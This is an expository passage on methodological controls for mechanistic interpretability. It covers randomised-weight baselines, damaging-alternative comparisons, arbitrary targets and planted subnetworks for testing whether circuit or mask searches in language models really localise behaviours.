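*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a network that has one input, X, and two internal units, A and B. X is 0 or 1, both units copy it, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Keeping only A or only B gives the right output. The two circuits have the same size and structure, so a preference for small circuits can't determine which one to choose.

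A different intervention does identify the full mechanism. Forcing A to be 1 while X is 0 makes the network output 1. A circuit that contains only B predicts 0, and a circuit that contains only A fails the corresponding test on B. Only the circuit with both units predicts every result. In a real model, however, researchers do not know in advance which units to force or to what values. More generally, according to the paper, the effect of intervening on a component is well defined and measurable, but it cannot establish that the component is the site of the mechanism.

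### Comparing with the most damaging alternatives

A simple improvement on the random mask is to compare against the most damaging of many alternatives. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which looks for circuits that distinguish living things from objects, compares the 20 edges ranked highest by EAP-IG with sets of 20 drawn from the next 180. It tests successive groups in rank order and 100 random sets, and keeps the most damaging of each kind. Neither does as much damage as the top 20 in any of the models.

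This control is much harder to beat than an average random mask, because all its candidates have high scores. The size of the difference is more informative than the order, because the second-ranked group does less damage than the first even in the calculation with no special weights, though only by a fifth. A sharp drop after the selected edges would suggest that they differ in kind from the rest, while a gradual decline would suggest that the cutoff is arbitrary.

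### Running the search where there is nothing to find

A stronger test is to repeat the whole search where it should fail. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends running the same method on networks with randomised weights and using a Monte Carlo p-value to compare the results. The title refers to a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.

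The paper's experiments use probes, not masks, but they show how much a randomised baseline can change a conclusion. Probes on every layer of BERT identified parts of speech better than a simple baseline did, but only those on the middle layers did significantly better than probes on randomised copies. In Pythia-160M, a probe on the token embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in the coordinates of places, and it still explained 38% after the embeddings had passed through randomised blocks. Only the later layers of the trained model gave clearly better predictions than the embeddings and architecture did by themselves.

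*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies the same check to a search for interpretable groups of dimensions in a model's activations. The score is the probability that a word with a given property ranks above a word without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Model | Score, trained | Score, random weights | Properties found with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
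| Gemma 3-4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random models score above 0.5 because some similarity between words remains in the input. The 11 properties in Mistral indicate roughly how many false discoveries to expect from this method. Each model had only one randomised copy, so the table does not show how much that number varies between copies.

A randomised network is a good control for the claim that the subnetwork a mask keeps is sufficient for a behaviour. It works less well for claims about removing a subnetwork, because a copy of GPT-2 with random weights gives every word a probability close to zero and so has no facts to suppress. Randomising a single block, which *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also proposes, keeps more of the model's abilities, but the researcher must check that the target behaviour survives.

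Arbitrary targets avoid this difficulty because the model stays intact. The seven WordNet sets in the GPT-2 experiments contain 99 facts, which a researcher could shuffle into seven mixed sets of the same sizes before repeating the searches. If the search suppresses a mixed set as strongly, with as few weights and as little harm to control facts, its success with "building" is no evidence that facts about buildings form a unit in the model. Holding out some facts from each set would strengthen the test. If the "building" mask removes something common to facts about buildings, it should also weaken the held-out facts about buildings, while a mask for a mixed set should not weaken that set's held-out facts.

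Searching within separate groups of weights tests location more directly. A researcher could divide the 42.5 million maskable weights at random into ten groups and run one search in each. If the search succeeds equally well in all ten, there are at least ten separate sets of weights whose removal suppresses the facts. If it succeeds only in the group that contains most of an earlier mask, the evidence for a location is much stronger.

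An existing result hints at what such a test might find. The learned masks in GPT-2 small were especially dense in the seventh block, but the search suppressed the target facts even more strongly, on average, when Bayazit and colleagues confined it to the last three blocks. Selecting weights in the seventh block was evidently unnecessary for suppressing the facts.

### Planting a known subnetwork

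None of these designs shows that the selected weights store a behaviour. To test that, researchers need a case in which they already know where the behaviour is stored. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, created such cases by writing new text into a small set of a language model's weights, then tested whether five methods could find those weights. In a second test, they switched off the neurons that each method selected for a passage the model had memorised in pretraining. The methods' rankings were consistent across the two tests, and methods adapted from pruning did well on both. But even the successful methods selected neurons that also mattered for other memorised passages.

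Other benchmarks plant whole algorithms. Some use programs compiled with Tracr, which several circuit searches recover. The models in *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) are trained to follow a known circuit, and their weights are more like those of ordinary transformers. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* objects to the assumption behind such benchmarks that a task has one correct mechanism. Recovering a planted circuit shows that a search can find a compact mechanism when one exists, but not that an ordinary model solves the task with one.

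Planting a fact in known weights could also show whether removal masks find the weights that store the fact or other weights the model needs to express it. Suppose a researcher teaches GPT-2 an invented fact by training 10,000 chosen weights and freezing the rest. Returning those weights to their earlier values erases the fact exactly. A mask search might instead suppress the fact by selecting weights in later blocks that only pass the information on. The mask would then suppress the fact more than any random mask does and leave the control facts unharmed, while containing few or none of the weights in which the fact was planted.

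### Which claim each design supports

The designs support different claims, and a positive result on one does not carry over to the others:

| Design | Result that would count | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the learned mask and matched random masks | The learned mask does more damage | The selected part is more necessary than a typical part of the same size |
| Add control facts and new wordings | Only the target suffers, in every wording | The part is necessary for this behaviour in particular |
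| Compare with the most damaging alternatives | Damage drops sharply after the selected part | The part is unusually important, and the cutoff is not arbitrary |
| Search again while avoiding the first mask | Repeated searches fail | The part may be the only one of its kind |
| Search in random regions | The search fails outside one region | The location matters, and not only the flexibility of the search |
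| Search in randomised networks | The search does much worse | The result depends on what the model learned in training |
| Search for arbitrary targets | The search does much worse | The target behaviour forms a unit in the model |
| Plant a behaviour in known weights | The search selects those weights | The search can find where a behaviour is stored, at least when it is compact |
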